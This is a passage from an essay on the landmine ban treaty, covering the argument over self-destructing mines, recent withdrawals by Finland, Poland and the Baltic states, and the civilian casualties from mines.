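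The argument about smart mines continued after the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) accepts that a smart mine may be safer than an ordinary one, but says it is still not safe, and that armies might scatter such mines in large numbers. In *it doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, an online discussion among deminers, one participant quotes a draft statement that how long mines stay indiscriminate "is not important", and replies that every deminer would prefer smart mines. He is surely right that duration matters, since a mine that works for ten years is dangerous for about 1,800 times as long as one that works for two days.

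The negotiators could accept all of this and still refuse the exception. They had to consider how governments would use it, as well as how a careful army could. Once some mines were legal, factories would go on making them, other armies would want them, and inspectors would have to check the timers. A complete ban is also easier to explain, and a government that breaks it is easier to shame. Such reasons can justify banning a weapon whose harm is contingent, though the ban also denies it to armies that would have used it carefully.

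### Leaving the treaty

For more than twenty years, the ban seemed to work well. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, totaling more than 55 million mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years most countries outside the treaty also largely avoided using mines.

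Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours have decided they need them too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, leaving 162 members.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. During the negotiations, some countries had opposed any right to withdraw, because governments would be most tempted to use it when the treaty mattered most.

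In December 2025 Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ended the Biden administration's limits on where American forces could use mines. Abramson reports that Hegseth let commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which Clinton had defended and the treaty bans. The ICRC says such mines often fail to self-destruct and are lethal while they remain active.

In *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), Droege and Brehm, two Red Cross lawyers, warned before the withdrawals that making exceptions to humanitarian treaties offers a "false promise of security". Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84% of them were civilians. The countries that left can answer that they did not cause these casualties, and that invasion also kills civilians.

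Finland plans to buy a million mines for about 100 million euros, and hopes to start making them at home in 2028. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) quotes the army's inspector of engineers, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, who says they will be of two types Finland had before it gave up its mines in 2012. One hangs above the ground, for example on a tree, and has a tripwire. The other explodes when somebody steps on it. Mikkonen doesn't mention self-destruct timers. If the new mines have none, an exception for self-destructing mines would not have covered them, so it might not have kept Finland in the treaty.

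Finland is still bound by the 1996 protocol, so it has moved from a ban to regulation. Mikkonen says the army will lay no live mines in peacetime, and that after a war it will know where its mines are and be able to clear them. This may be achievable if the army keeps good maps and still holds the ground. But most of Finland's past accidents with anti-personnel mines happened in Lapland after the Second World War, and after a war with Russia the army may lack good maps and no longer hold the mined ground.
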